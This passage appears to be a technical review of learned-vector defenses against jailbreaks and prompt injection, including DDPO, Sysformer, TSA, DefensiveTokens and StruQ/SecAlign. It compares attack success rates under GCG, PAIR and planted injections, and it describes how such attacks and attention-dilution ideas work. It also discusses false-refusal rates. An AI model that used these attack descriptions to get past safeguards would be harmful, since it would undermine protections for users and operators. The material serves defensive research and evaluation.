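The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. In all five models tested, the average cosine fell through the early layers, was lowest at 62% to 81% of the model's depth, and then rose again. In a 32-layer model, the lowest point would be between layers 20 and 26.

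The rule measures the similarity between harmful and harmless requests but not the similarity within each group. Suppose any two requests have a cosine of about 0.5 at one layer, whatever their group, while at another layer the cosine is 0.7 between groups and 0.95 within them. The second layer separates the groups much better, but the rule would select the first. Obidov and colleagues did not test the defense at other layers, so it's unclear how much the choice of layer matters.

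At run time, DDPO works as follows.

1. The model processes the request through layer $N$. The input has one extra, empty row after the last token, masked so that it has no effect on the other rows.
2. A network with two layers and 512 hidden units takes the activations at the request's last token and computes one vector from them.
3. The vector replaces the empty row, and the mask comes off. Layers $N+1$ and above then process it like any other position.
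4. The model keeps this vector for the whole response, so the network runs only once per request.

For a model with 4,096 numbers per position, the network has about 4.2 million trained values. That is roughly 200 times as many as five DefensiveTokens, but only 0.05% of the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model. Training adjusts only this small network, and the targets are a standard refusal for harmful requests and a helpful answer for harmless ones. The training data includes only 50 jailbreaks, which are GCG strings and hand-written prompts.

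Because the new row comes last, the model would predict the first word of its response from that position. The network therefore intervenes where the answer begins, after the model has largely processed the request's meaning. It may have learned something close to a harmfulness detector that triggers refusals. If so, DDPO's protection depends on the activations at layer $N$ still looking harmful when the request is disguised. This may not always hold, since Zhao and colleagues found that some persuasive rewordings make a harmful request look harmless inside the model.

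### DDPO against a fixed vector at the same layer

Obidov and colleagues tested DDPO on five open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. For each of nine attack types, they used 230 unseen harmful requests from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and HarmBench. One attack type is the plain request, six use gradients to search for an attack string (including GCG), and the other two are PAIR and hand-written jailbreaks.

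To test whether computing the vector for each request matters, they also trained a single fixed vector on the same data and inserted it at the same layer. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the nine attacks, and it includes the older fixed defenses that they re-ran.

| Model | No defense | PAT | RPO | DRO | Fixed vector at layer $N$ | DDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6.8% | 5.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 12.3% | 0.8% |
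| DeepSeek-7B | 59.5% | 62.1% | 58.0% | 40.1% | 22.9% | 0.4% |
| Vicuna-13B | 35.4% | 21.3% | 3.0% | 16.2% | 47.2% | 0.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.6% | 8.7% | 3.5% | 6.1% | 9.5% | 1.4% |
| OpenChat-3.5 (7B) | 71.2% | 69.3% | 71.4% | 62.9% | 79.3% | 1.0% |

On the three weaker models, DDPO's average attack success rates of 0.4% to 1.4% are far below those of the other defenses. Seven of the nine attack types were absent from its training data, though five of those seven search for strings much as GCG does. PAIR is the better test of generalization because it produces ordinary text. DDPO cut PAIR's success rate from 97.1% on undefended OpenChat to 4.4%, and from 73.4% to 3.5% on Vicuna. DDPO did slightly worse than the three older defenses on plain harmful requests to Llama-3, which answered 2.6% of them with DDPO and none with the older defenses.

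DDPO also kept the models useful. The defended models answered between 93% and 98% of 500 harmless requests chosen because they sound harmful. Llama-2, which is prone to false refusals, answered 93.2% with DDPO and 69.4% without it.

The fixed vector did worse than no defense on Llama-3, Vicuna and OpenChat. With it, these models answered 96% to 99% of the tricky harmless requests, so training seems to have made the vector encourage compliance in general. Different weights for the two loss terms might have given a different balance.

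This is good evidence that a single vector in that position has to depend on the request, but weaker evidence against fixed vectors in general. A fixed vector at the end of the input holds no information about the request, so the remaining layers have to bring that information in before the model can start its answer. Fixed vectors at the front, as in DefensiveTokens, leave the request's last position untouched. Obidov and colleagues didn't train any such vectors on their data, but they tried computing five or ten vectors per request instead of one, which brought no consistent improvement.

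Differences of one or two percentage points between the defended and undefended models mean little. With 230 requests per attack, each success rate must be a multiple of about 0.43 points. The defended rates are multiples of this, but the undefended ones aren't (3.12% would be 7.2 successes), so the undefended models must have been tested on a different number of requests.

### The re-test of PAT, RPO and DRO

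The fixed defenses did worst on the models that most needed protection. On OpenChat and DeepSeek, which have little safety training, PAT and RPO changed the average attack success rate by less than three points, and sometimes increased it. DRO helped somewhat on DeepSeek.

One possible reason is that PAT takes its target refusals from the model itself, and undefended OpenChat answered 62.9% of plain harmful requests. Without filtering, many of these targets would be compliant answers. DDPO instead trains toward a prewritten refusal, which a poorly aligned model can learn as easily as a cautious one.

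The next table shows how the defenses affected ordinary use. Each cell gives the share of tricky harmless requests the model answered, followed by its MMLU score.

| Model | No defense | PAT | RPO | DRO | DDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 94.5% / 65.5 | 75.8% / 42.8 | 70.6% / 47.7 | 92.4% / 47.2 | 97.8% / 63.5 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 91.5% / 47.1 | 86.8% / 32.2 | 97.6% / 34.3 | 95.4% / 37.5 | 94.6% / 46.4 |
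| Vicuna-13B | 90.9% / 54.7 | 79.0% / 40.6 | 11.8% / 26.0 | 85.4% / 33.9 | 95.8% / 53.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 69.4% / 50.2 | 68.4% / 38.1 | 70.0% / 39.3 | 76.2% / 33.9 | 93.2% / 50.1 |
| OpenChat-3.5 (7B) | 96.5% / 60.8 | 96.2% / 57.6 | 89.2% / 49.9 | 98.0% / 45.9 | 95.6% / 60.9 |

With RPO, Vicuna had an attack success rate of 3.0% but answered only 11.8% of the harmless requests. Its MMLU score was 26.0, barely above the 25 expected from guessing on its four-option questions. RPO's loss has no term that would preserve performance on ordinary questions. On average over the five models, MMLU fell by 13 points with PAT, 16 with RPO and 16 with DRO, compared with less than one point with DDPO.

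These numbers are hard to reconcile with those of Mo and colleagues, who reported an average attack success rate of 1.8% for PAT on Vicuna-7B, compared with 21.3% on Vicuna-13B in the re-test. The re-test included hand-written jailbreaks, which Mo and colleagues did not use and which succeeded 77.4% of the time against PAT. Without them, the re-test's average is still 14.2%. Both groups used GCG and PAIR, which each succeeded 1% of the time in Mo and colleagues' test, but 24.8% and 46.5% of the time, respectively, in the re-test.

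The two groups also tested different sizes of Vicuna, one with 7 billion parameters and the other with 13 billion. But both tested Llama-2-7B, and their results still disagree on that model.

| Llama-2-7B, without defense → with PAT | Mo and colleagues | Obidov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GCG success rate | 36% → 0% | 12.0% → 9.6% |
| PAIR success rate | 60% → 1% | 3.8% → 5.2% |
| MMLU | 50.5 → 50.2 | 50.2 → 38.1 |

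PAIR succeeded against the undefended model 60% of the time in one test and 3.8% in the other. The two versions of the attack were evidently very different, perhaps in the number of attempts, the helper model or the judge. Mo and colleagues used a strict GPT-4 judge for PAIR, and Obidov and colleagues don't state how they judged responses. The requests also differed, as Mo and colleagues trained and tested on AdvBench, while the re-test mixed in requests from two other benchmarks.

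None of this explains the MMLU scores, which involve no attacker or judge. Mo and colleagues did see signs that PAT reduces the model's knowledge. On MT-bench, it raised the scores for coding and reasoning but lowered those for science and the humanities, which they connect to its slightly lower MMLU scores. But that MMLU drop was 0.3 points, far smaller than the 12-point drop.

The same discrepancy appears with the other two defenses on Llama-2-7B. Mo and colleagues measured an MMLU score of 49.8 with DRO, compared with 33.9 in the re-test, and Zhou and colleagues found no change with RPO. All three defenses lost 11 to 16 points in the re-test but less than one elsewhere. Since they were trained in different ways, the most likely explanation is a shared cause in the re-test's setup. The fixed prefixes may have interfered with the format of the multiple-choice questions, or they may have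 come from another model or a short training run. Obidov and colleagues give no settings for the rival methods, so readers of their paper cannot check either possibility.

The MMLU comparison is therefore the least trustworthy. The weak protection on OpenChat and DeepSeek is more believable because it fits how PAT and RPO work, but a group with no method of its own to promote needs to confirm it. Obidov and colleagues also gave DDPO an advantage by including hand-written jailbreaks in its training data. These were the most effective attacks against the fixed defenses on four of the five models. Their threat model gives the attacker full knowledge of the model's weights, but they report no attack optimized against DDPO, so its low attack success rates apply only to attackers who don't adapt to it.

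### Rewriting the system prompt for each request

*Sysformer*, from researchers at Georgia Tech and Visa, keeps the vectors in front of the user's text. A small trained module takes the embeddings of the developer's system prompt and those of the user's request, and returns a modified system prompt of the same length. With $E[s]$ for the system prompt's embeddings and $E[x]$ for the request's, the module computes

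$$\hat{S}^{(0)} = E[s], \qquad \hat{S}^{(l)} = \mathrm{CrossAttention}\big(\mathrm{SelfAttention}(\hat{S}^{(l-1)}),\ E[x]\big), \qquad l = 1, 2$$

In each of the two rounds, the rows of the system prompt first exchange information with one another and then take in information from the request. The frozen model receives $\hat{S}^{(2)}$ followed by the unchanged request.

Because of their position, the new vectors can influence how the model processes the request from the first layer, which is an advantage over DDPO. But the module has poorer information to work with. It uses the embedding table, which gives each word the same numbers in any context, whereas DDPO's network starts from activations in which the model has already combined the words. Replacing the table with two dedicated text-embedding models did not improve the results.

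Training combines up to five goals.

- For harmful requests, the model should produce a fixed refusal.
- For harmless ones, it should begin with a template such as "Sure, here is", or reproduce the answer it gave with the original system prompt.
- A linear classifier on the model's last layer should be able to tell the two kinds of request apart.
- The new system prompt should stay close to the original one, so that the developer's instructions survive.
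- Optionally, the model should also keep giving good answers to ordinary instructions from Alpaca.

The researchers tuned the weights of these goals for each model, and the best settings varied. On most models, the template worked better than the model's own answers. "Sure, here is" is also the opening that GCG optimizes its attack strings to produce, so the module learns to make the attacker's target output more likely whenever a request looks harmless.

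They compared the module with the written system prompt alone and with a fixed soft prompt trained on the same losses. The test set from JailbreakBench has 30 harmful and 30 harmless requests, so one request changes a refusal rate by 3.3 percentage points. Each cell gives the share of harmful requests refused, followed by the share of harmless requests refused.

| Model | Written system prompt | Fixed soft prompt | Sysformer |
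|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 33% / 7% | 40% / 7% | 93% / 17% |
| Llama-2-7B | 100% / 70% | 100% / 57% | 90% / 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% / 30% | 100% / 30% | 97% / 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10% / 3% | 17% / 3% | 90% / 20% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 83% / 13% | 87% / 13% | 100% / 10% |

The module removed nearly all false refusals from Llama-2 and Llama-3.1, which had been refusing too much, but it also made them miss a few harmful requests. Zephyr and Phi had been refusing too little, and the module raised their refusals of harmful requests to 90% or more. Their false refusals also rose, from 2 to 5 out of 30 on Zephyr and from 1 to 6 on Phi, although the researchers describe them as constant.

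The fixed soft prompt is a suspiciously weak baseline. On Llama-3.1 its refusal rates are identical to those of the written prompt it started from, which suggests that training barely changed it. The researchers tried learning rates of only 0.0001 and 0.00001, whereas Chen and colleagues found that even 0.01 was too low for their vectors, although suitable rates depend on the optimizer and the starting point. Fixed vectors also did better in another baseline, where five of them, placed after the request and trained on the same losses, made Phi refuse 57% of harmful requests, compared with 17% for the fixed system prompt. One of the fixed prompt's results on the second benchmark, StrongREJECT, also looks like a copying error, because 40% of 94 harmful requests is not a whole number. So the experiment shows that the module works on direct requests but probably overstates its lead over fixed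 vectors.

The module initially failed against jailbreaks. When the researchers applied 16 attack strategies to the harmful test requests, refusal rates stayed close to those of the baselines. They then expanded the training data with examples of six of these strategies, including PAIR, GCG strings and a prompt that forbids apologies. They report that every model except Phi then refused almost all jailbreaks.

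Their own broader test is less favorable. Over 28 attacks, 22 of them absent from training, the average refusal rate was 48% on Zephyr, 53% on Phi, 67% on Llama-2 and 73% on Mistral. The rates on the training attacks were similar, at 49% to 74%, so unfamiliar attacks weren't the main reason for the low refusal rates. A response that isn't a refusal may still be useless to the attacker, especially after attacks that garble the request, so the attack success rate could be lower than these figures imply. Even so, the module falls well short of DDPO's reported results.

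The researchers tested no model above 8 billion parameters because training backpropagates through the whole frozen model and they ran out of memory. They acknowledge that letting the user's text shape the system prompt could open a new route for attacks, but they expect such attacks to be difficult because the module uses shallow features of the text. That reason is not very reassuring, since the module is differentiable and an attacker with the weights could run a GCG-style search through it.

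### Changing the request's own embeddings

*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (TSA; Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) leaves the user's words unchanged and adjusts the numbers that represent them until the model's response passes a moderation check. The method adds no vectors and trains nothing in advance.

The check is OpenAI's Moderation API, a service that scores a text from 0 to 1 in 13 categories of harm, such as violence or illicit activity. If $X$ is the matrix of the request's embeddings, $f(X)$ the model's response and $s_c$ the score in category $c$, the quantity to minimize is

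$$\Phi(X) = \max_{c}\ s_c\big(f(X)\big)$$

The API provides no gradients, so TSA estimates one by trial. It adds random noise $U_i$ to the embeddings, generates a response for each noisy version and compares the scores:

$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i) - \Phi(X)}{\mu}\, U_i, \qquad X \leftarrow X - \eta\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

Here $n$ is 8, $\mu$ sets the size of the noise and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Suppose the original response scores 0.60 and $\mu$ is 0.1. A noisy version that scores 0.20 gets a weight of −4, and one that scores 0.65 gets a weight of +0.5. The step then moves the embeddings strongly toward the first noise pattern and slightly away from the second. TSA repeats this up to ten times and stops as soon as a response scores below 0.1. If the original response already scores below 0.1, TSA leaves it unchanged.

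Saglam and Kalogerias tested five models of 1 to 20 billion parameters, a wider range than in most work on defensive prefixes. They used 2,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak, which are disguised with tactics from real jailbreaks, and 400 direct ones from HarmBench. The table shows how many requests led to responses that the API flagged as harmful.

| Model | WildJailbreak: before → after | HarmBench: before → after |
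|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17 → 0 | 16 → 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 165 → 0 | 8 → 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 218 → 0 | 17 → 0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (4B) | 126 → 0 | 8 → 0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 278 → 59 | 42 → 14 |

On Llama-3.1, three other run-time defenses left between 85 and 199 flagged responses on WildJailbreak. One of them was SmoothLLM, which left 122.

The zeros are weaker evidence than they look because the same API guides the search and grades the result. Unless it runs out of attempts, the search continues until the score falls below 0.1, so the final response will almost always be unflagged. No second judge checked the responses, and each was only 128 tokens long, so harmful content later in an answer would go unnoticed. The API also has no category for copyright infringement, which HarmBench includes.

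The estimated gradient may also contribute little. Chen and colleagues found that the numbers in Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary embeddings have an average magnitude of about 0.008. The noise TSA adds on that model has an average magnitude of about 0.08, ten times as large, so the trial inputs are mostly noise. If the model answers all eight trial inputs with harmless or meaningless text, they all get the same weight and the estimated gradient is just an average of random directions.

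The sensitivity tests fit this reading. On Llama-3.1, a single trial did about as well as 32, and changing the noise level thirtyfold made little difference. Saglam and Kalogerias explain that jailbroken requests lie close to a broad safe region, which a crude step can reach. That may well be true, but if so, a random step of the same length, followed by another moderation check, might work equally well, and they didn't report that comparison. RESTA, one of the rival defenses, adds random noise and left 199 flagged responses, but it picks its response by majority vote instead of retrying until the score is low.

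TSA didn't raise moderation scores on 210 harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. This was nearly certain in advance, since TSA leaves responses that score below 0.1 unchanged and changes the others only to lower their scores. Moderation scores can't measure whether the changed answers still helped the user.

Gemma's results show that TSA, like the fixed prefixes, is limited by the model's safety training. When that training is thin, the search often finds no nearby version of the request that leads to a harmless answer. Saglam and Kalogerias conclude that TSA amplifies a model's existing alignment and can't fully replace it. TSA also needs access to the embeddings and takes about 8 to 29 seconds for each request it has to change.

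They tried reversing the search to produce jailbreaks and got no meaningfully harmful output. They interpret this as a sign that safety training keeps a model safe on inputs close to a request. A more modest explanation is that the search could not tell which changes would help, because most responses already scored near zero and small random changes left them there. Zhao and colleagues' Adversarial Prompt, trained with real gradients, did elicit harmful answers, though many of the models tested had little safety training.

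### Fixed vectors in a retrieval system

Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) use "dynamic" in a different sense in *DSPrompt*. Their vectors are the same for every input, but the attack changes during training. The vectors protect systems that answer questions by first fetching matching documents, each an image with a caption, from a database. An attacker can plant a document whose image has been invisibly altered so that the search model ranks it among the best matches.

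The defense inserts one, two or four trained vectors at each layer of the frozen search model, with more in the deeper layers. At every training step, an inner attack builds a new poisoned document by picking the most effective caption from a set of candidates and then altering the image in 20 small gradient steps, as in Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. Training adjusts the vectors so that the model ranks the poisoned document below the genuine one while keeping its representations of clean documents close to the originals. An inner attack is easier to run on images than on text because pixels can change gradually.

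On the attack type used in training, the share of answers that matched the attacker's target fell from 81.2% to 6.7% on one dataset and from 62.7% to 4.4% on another. For two attacks not used in training, the share fell from 87% to 0.6% and from 60% to 12%. The average time per question rose from 3.6 to 6.7 seconds, although Liu and colleagues describe the added overhead as negligible. The largest side effect was on the dataset with the 0.6% result, where the original search model scored the retrieved documents as only about 70% as relevant as those the undefended system found.

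## Robustness compared with training the weights

Training a defensive prefix of five vectors requires the same access to a model as training its weights, so anyone who can do it could usually fine-tune the model instead. To measure what a developer gives up by choosing the prefix, Chen and colleagues compared DefensiveTokens with three defenses that train the weights and three that use written prompts. They tested Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Falcon3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on five injection benchmarks.

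### The rivals

StruQ, which supplied the vectors' loss and training recipe, was originally a method for training the weights. It puts trusted instructions and untrusted data in separate slots of the input and fine-tunes the model to follow only the trusted instructions. Chen and colleagues trained two versions. StruQ-Full updates every weight, while StruQ-LoRA trains a small adapter that adds corrections to the query and value matrices in the attention layers. Queries help determine how much each position draws on the others, and values determine what content is passed between them. The adapter has about 27 million parameters for an 8-billion-parameter model, or 0.34% as many. SecAlign-LoRA also trains an adapter, but with the stricter DPO loss.

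All the trained defenses used the undefended model's own answers as training targets, but the comparison is still slightly biased toward the vectors. Chen and colleagues tuned the vectors' settings on AlpacaFarm, one of the test sets, while the fine-tuning runs used one set of recommended settings for all four models.

The three written defenses are Reminder, Sandwich and TextGrad. Reminder is a sentence telling the model not to follow instructions in the data. Sandwich repeats the user's task after the data, and TextGrad uses GPT-4o to repeatedly rewrite a system prompt.

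### Hand-written injections

The table gives attack success rates averaged over the four models. InjecAgent is a tool-calling benchmark, and the other four use ordinary text tasks.

| Defense | AlpacaFarm | SEP | TaskTracker | CyberSecEval2 | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 79.6% | 27.0% | 40.5% | 26.6% |
| Sandwich | 68.4% | 64.3% | 11.0% | 39.6% | 12.8% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.7% | 4.3% | 0.24% | 10.9% | 5.2% |
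| StruQ-LoRA | 0.7% | 4.6% | 0.24% | 16.4% | 1.5% |
| StruQ-Full | 0% | 1.2% | 0.20% | 8.2% | 0.6% |
| SecAlign-LoRA | 0.6% | 14.0% | 0.51% | 18.2% | 2.0% |

On the text tasks, five vectors do about as well as an adapter with more than a thousand times as many trained parameters. TaskTracker, the largest benchmark, can't rank the trained defenses because 14 of the 16 combinations of trained defense and model have an attack success rate between 0.18% and 0.27%. Those rates correspond to roughly 60 to 80 cases out of 31,000, and the judge may be labeling many of the same cases as successes regardless of the defense.

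SEP separates the defenses better than CyberSecEval2, which has only 55 cases, too few for a gap of a few points to mean much. On SEP, the defensive vectors match StruQ-LoRA and beat SecAlign-LoRA, which let through 35.4% of attacks on Falcon3. StruQ-Full does better than all of them. On Llama-3.1, its attack success rate was 0.2%, while Chen and colleagues found rates of 1.5% to 4.2% across five sets of vectors. StruQ-LoRA's 1.4% on the same model is close enough to that range that the difference could be chance.

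The written defenses were far weaker. TextGrad blocked every AlpacaFarm injection on Llama-3, but it did so by making the model's responses much worse, and the model's win rate on SEP fell from 50.0 to 1.1.

### Optimized attack strings

The differences are larger when GCG optimizes a string appended to the planted instruction. GCG had access to the vectors when it attacked DefensiveTokens. The table gives its success rates on the 208 AlpacaFarm cases.

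| Model | No defense | DefensiveTokens | StruQ-LoRA | StruQ-Full | SecAlign-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 94.7% | 37.5% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.2% | 24.6% | 10.1% | 17.3% | 1.0% |
| Falcon3-7B | 94.2% | 59.4% | 73.1% | 48.8% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.7% | 73.6% | 65.4% | 46.2% | 64.9% |
| Average | 95.2% | 48.8% | 38.4% | 28.8% | 37.4% |

Chen and colleagues call the vectors "slightly weaker" than weight-level training, which understates the gap on the two Llama models. On Llama-3, GCG broke the vectors in 78 cases and SecAlign-LoRA in 4. On Falcon3, however, the vectors were more robust than either adapter, and on Qwen2.5 they trailed the adapters by only eight or nine points. The averages therefore combine two models on which weight-level training was much stronger with two on which its advantage was small or reversed.

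The adapters may have had unsuitable settings for Falcon3 and Qwen2.5. StruQ-Full also cut Falcon3's SEP win rate from 50.5 to 31.3, which a learning rate chosen for that model might have avoided. If so, the Llama rows better show what careful fine-tuning can do. Or these two models may be harder to defend by any method, which would fit the earlier result that one vector protected Llama but not Falcon3 or Qwen2.5. Chen and colleagues trained each adapter once per model, so we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

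The weight-trained defenses in the table all learned from prepared injections, so none is adversarially trained. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with DefensiveTokens, does train the weights adversarially. For each training example, a language model proposes injections and improves them over up to 240 attempts, and the defended model then trains on the strongest. Across three attacks that adapt to the defense, SecPO's attack success rates were 1.5 to 14.5 times lower than those of Meta-SecAlign, SecAlign's successor.

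Their second change is to SecAlign's loss. DPO compares the probability of each response with the probability the undefended model gives it on the attacked input. This keeps the new model close to the old one on inputs where the old one obeys the attacker. SecPO instead uses the undefended model's probabilities on the clean input, which lowered attack success rates by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. So weight-level training can do better than SecAlign-LoRA, and the gap between the vectors and the best current method is probably larger than the table suggests.

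### Tool calls and usefulness

InjecAgent tests whether an instruction planted in a tool's output makes the model call a malicious tool. The vectors reduced the average success rate about fivefold, but every weight-trained defense reduced it more. Most of the remaining successes come from Qwen2.5, where 15.8% of attacks worked. On Llama-3.1, 0.6% of attacks succeeded against the vectors, compared with 3.9% against StruQ-LoRA and 1.8% against StruQ-Full.

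*Heads of Security* (2026) gives reason for caution about the near-zero attack success rates of fine-tuned models. It re-ran SecAlign's own InjecAgent protocol, which asks for tool calls in a fixed text format, and the SecAlign model produced invalid output in 90% to 95% of the held-out cases. In one setting, 91 of 100 outputs were invalid, and the attack success rate was 0% because an agent that can't make a valid call can't make the attacker's call either. Chen and colleagues' figures count all outputs, valid or not, so invalid output may also explain some of their low InjecAgent rates, possibly including those for the vectors.

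The vectors were as useful as the undefended models on ordinary instructions. The first column is the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaFarm, and the second is the win rate against Llama-3-8B on SEP.

| Defense | AlpacaFarm win rate | SEP win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 52.3 |
| DefensiveTokens | 29.7 | 51.1 |
| StruQ-LoRA | 29.6 | 49.6 |
| SecAlign-LoRA | 28.7 | 48.7 |
| StruQ-Full | 28.1 | 46.5 |

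Chen and colleagues conclude that the vectors reduce usefulness less than any other defense. Their lead over StruQ-LoRA is too small to matter much, and StruQ-Full's low scores come mostly from the Falcon3 run. On these measures, the vectors seem to reduce usefulness no more than fine-tuning does.

### Re-tests by other researchers

*Semantic Overlays* compares DefensiveTokens with Meta-SecAlign on Llama-3.1-8B, and its results are much less favorable to DefensiveTokens. The SEP benchmark plants a question in the data. "Utility" is how often the model answers such questions when the user asks them. "Separation" is how often it ignores the planted question, counting only questions it answers when the user asks them.

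| Llama-3.1-8B | SEP separation | SEP utility | TensorTrust ASR | PIArena ASR (HotpotQA and NQ) | PIArena ASR (SQuAD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 29.9% | 91.3% | 68.9% | 59.0% | 95.0% |
| DefensiveTokens | 80.7% | 55.3% | 36.5% | 3.0% | 17.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 97.9% | 78.7% | 43.2% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

TensorTrust contains attacks that people wrote against access-control prompts, and PIArena hides realistic injections, such as phishing links, in retrieved passages. The vectors did slightly better than Meta-SecAlign on TensorTrust, though neither defended well. On the other tests, the vectors let through more attacks than Meta-SecAlign did.

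The drop in SEP utility from 91.3% to 55.3% is the most worrying result. With the vectors, the model ignored almost half of the extra questions from the user. Chen and colleagues' win rates would not show this because they compare answers to single instructions. The training data is probably the cause. A second instruction in that data nearly always comes from an attacker, so the model learns to ignore second instructions in general. Meta-SecAlign also lost utility, but less than half as much. The SEP figures for Llama come from only 300 items, and the comparison appears in a paper that promotes a rival defense.

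A more general drawback appears when the planted text is part of the material the model has to work on. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, built 1,168 test cases in which obeying the planted text, treating it as data and ignoring it each lead to a different output. In one, the user asks for a list of all universities in a document that contains the planted question "What state is Stanford University in?" A model that obeys the question answers "California", one that treats it as data adds Stanford to the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out.

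Undefended Llama-3.1-8B avoided obeying planted instructions in 50.9% of cases and avoided ignoring the planted text in 92.3%. With SecAlign, the figures were 99.3% and 73.9%. DefensiveTokens on Qwen2.5-7B reached 96.9% on the first measure. Hermon and colleagues also found that defenses equally good at preventing obedience can differ on the second measure, because some lead the model to treat the planted text as data and others make it drop harmless content. SecAlign and DefensiveTokens are trained on target answers written as if the planted text were absent. A translation system trained on such targets may learn to leave out sentences that look like commands when it should translate them.

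### Why a prefix might be weaker

Chen, Peng and colleagues define an ideal defense against injection. On an attacked input, it gives each response the probability that the undefended model gives it once the injection is gone:

$$\pi_{\text{ideal}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{inj}}) = \pi_{\text{undef}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

The training targets of DefensiveTokens are sampled from the right-hand side, so the vectors are also optimized toward this ideal, which doesn't suit translation, as noted above. If they fall short of it, either the training data lacks some attacks or five vectors can't change a frozen model's behavior enough.

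The number of trained parameters may limit robustness, but it can't fully explain the results. Five vectors for Llama-3 contain 20,480 parameters, compared with 27 million in the adapter and 8 billion in the whole model. Yet the vectors beat both adapters on Falcon3 under GCG, and StruQ-LoRA beat StruQ-Full on Llama-3.1.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, argue that the limit is structural. Let $A_{ij}$ be the attention that position $i$ pays to position $j$ of the text in one attention layer, and $t_i$ the layer's output at position $i$. Now put one trained vector $s$ in front, and let $p_i$ be the share of attention it takes from position $i$. If the text's own inputs to the layer stay the same, then

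$$A^{\text{new}}_{ij} = (1-p_i)\,A_{ij}, \qquad t^{\text{new}}_i = p_i\, W_V s + (1-p_i)\, t_i$$

where $W_V$ is the layer's value matrix. Suppose a position pays 60% of its attention to a planted instruction and 40% to the user's. A prefix that takes half of the attention reduces these to 30% and 20%, but the planted instruction still gets one and a half times as much as the user's. The output is a blend of the old output and a fixed vector that doesn't depend on the text. Fine-tuning, by contrast, can change the query matrix and reverse the ratio, and the adapters in Chen and colleagues' experiment adjust exactly that matrix.

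A longer prefix lets the added vector point in more directions, but Petrov and colleagues found that real prefixes hardly use these extra directions. The attention on each prefix position stayed nearly the same across inputs.

The experiments used tiny transformers and prefixes with trained vectors at every layer. This method is stronger than a soft prompt, which has trained vectors only at the input.

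- A one-layer model that had learned to sort numbers in ascending order could learn descending order through full fine-tuning (85% accuracy) but not through a prefix (0%).
- A model that had learned four tasks and chose among them at random did the right one 90% to 98% of the time with a prefix trained for that task.
- In a deeper model, a prefix could combine two learned skills, sorting and adding one to each number, with 93% accuracy. It failed at a new task that required counting repeated numbers.
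- A small LoRA adapter with exactly as many trained numbers as the failed prefix solved the counting task with 92% accuracy.

The last result is the best evidence that the location of the trained parameters matters, not how many there are. Petrov and colleagues conclude that a prefix can bring out or combine skills the model already has but may not be able to teach new ones. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by treating a trained model as a Bayesian predictor over its training distribution. A prompt conditions that predictor on extra evidence, which can change the probability it gives to tasks it already considers possible. Some target tasks can be reached only by tuning the weights.

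### How far the theory applies to defenses

The result about attention holds within a single layer. The prefix changes that layer's output, which is the next layer's input, so it can change attention there. Petrov and colleagues show for two layers that the prefix adds terms to the attention score between two positions, each depending on only one of them. It adds no term for how well the two positions match, which fine-tuning can change.

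A prefix may be enough to defend against prompt injection. The defense mainly needs the model to pay less attention to instructions in the data slot, and whether a token belongs to such an instruction is a property of that token alone. If the early layers already represent this property, a prefix can use it in later layers. The prompt-leaking defense of Yang and colleagues relies on a similar shift of attention, and it worked.

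The success on hand-written injections also suggests that the four models already had most of the ability needed to resist them. They can answer the user's question when the data contains no injection, and the vectors only have to make them do the same when it does.

The theory covers vectors placed before the text, and Petrov and colleagues say it doesn't necessarily apply to soft prompts placed after the text. They used toy models and leave open how far the limits apply to large ones. They also prove that, with specially constructed weights, a single vector can act as a lookup table that controls the model's response to any one-token input. Their later work shows that a prefix alone can make a transformer with suitable weights approximate any sequence-to-sequence function. Real models don't have such weights, but the proofs rule out a general claim that prefixes are weaker than fine-tuning.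 An earlier abstract of *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* called soft prompts "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning, and the later one replaced "strictly" with "potentially".

The theory explains the results for optimized strings only indirectly. A prefix does not change the weights, so the model keeps its full ability to follow a planted instruction, and the vectors only bias it against doing so. An attack string is also part of the input, so it can bias the model the other way. Petrov and colleagues similarly take jailbreaks as a sign that safety training hides undesirable skills without removing them.

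The formula above suggests another way for an attacker to weaken a prefix. The share $p_i$ depends on the other positions, because all positions divide a fixed amount of attention. Suppose the prefix and the ordinary text have equal attention weight, so that the prefix gets half. An attack string with twice the attention weight of the ordinary text would cut the prefix's share to a quarter, which would weaken the defense. An attacker can't dilute a change to the model's weights in this way. This is only a conjecture about real models, which could be tested by measuring attention to the prefix vectors before and after a GCG attack succeeds.

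### Jailbreaks

*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared prefixes with adversarial training of the weights as defenses against jailbreaks. The two prefix methods were a plain soft prompt, trained as Lester and colleagues proposed, and DRO. The weight-level methods all use latent adversarial training, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes as adversarial training that searches for attacks in the model's internal activations instead of its input.

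LAT is the original version, and Targeted-LAT is a later variant. ReFAT uses a simpler inner attack. It subtracts the refusal direction from the activations and trains the model to refuse anyway. LATPC, the method that Yi and colleagues propose, subtracts only part of that direction:

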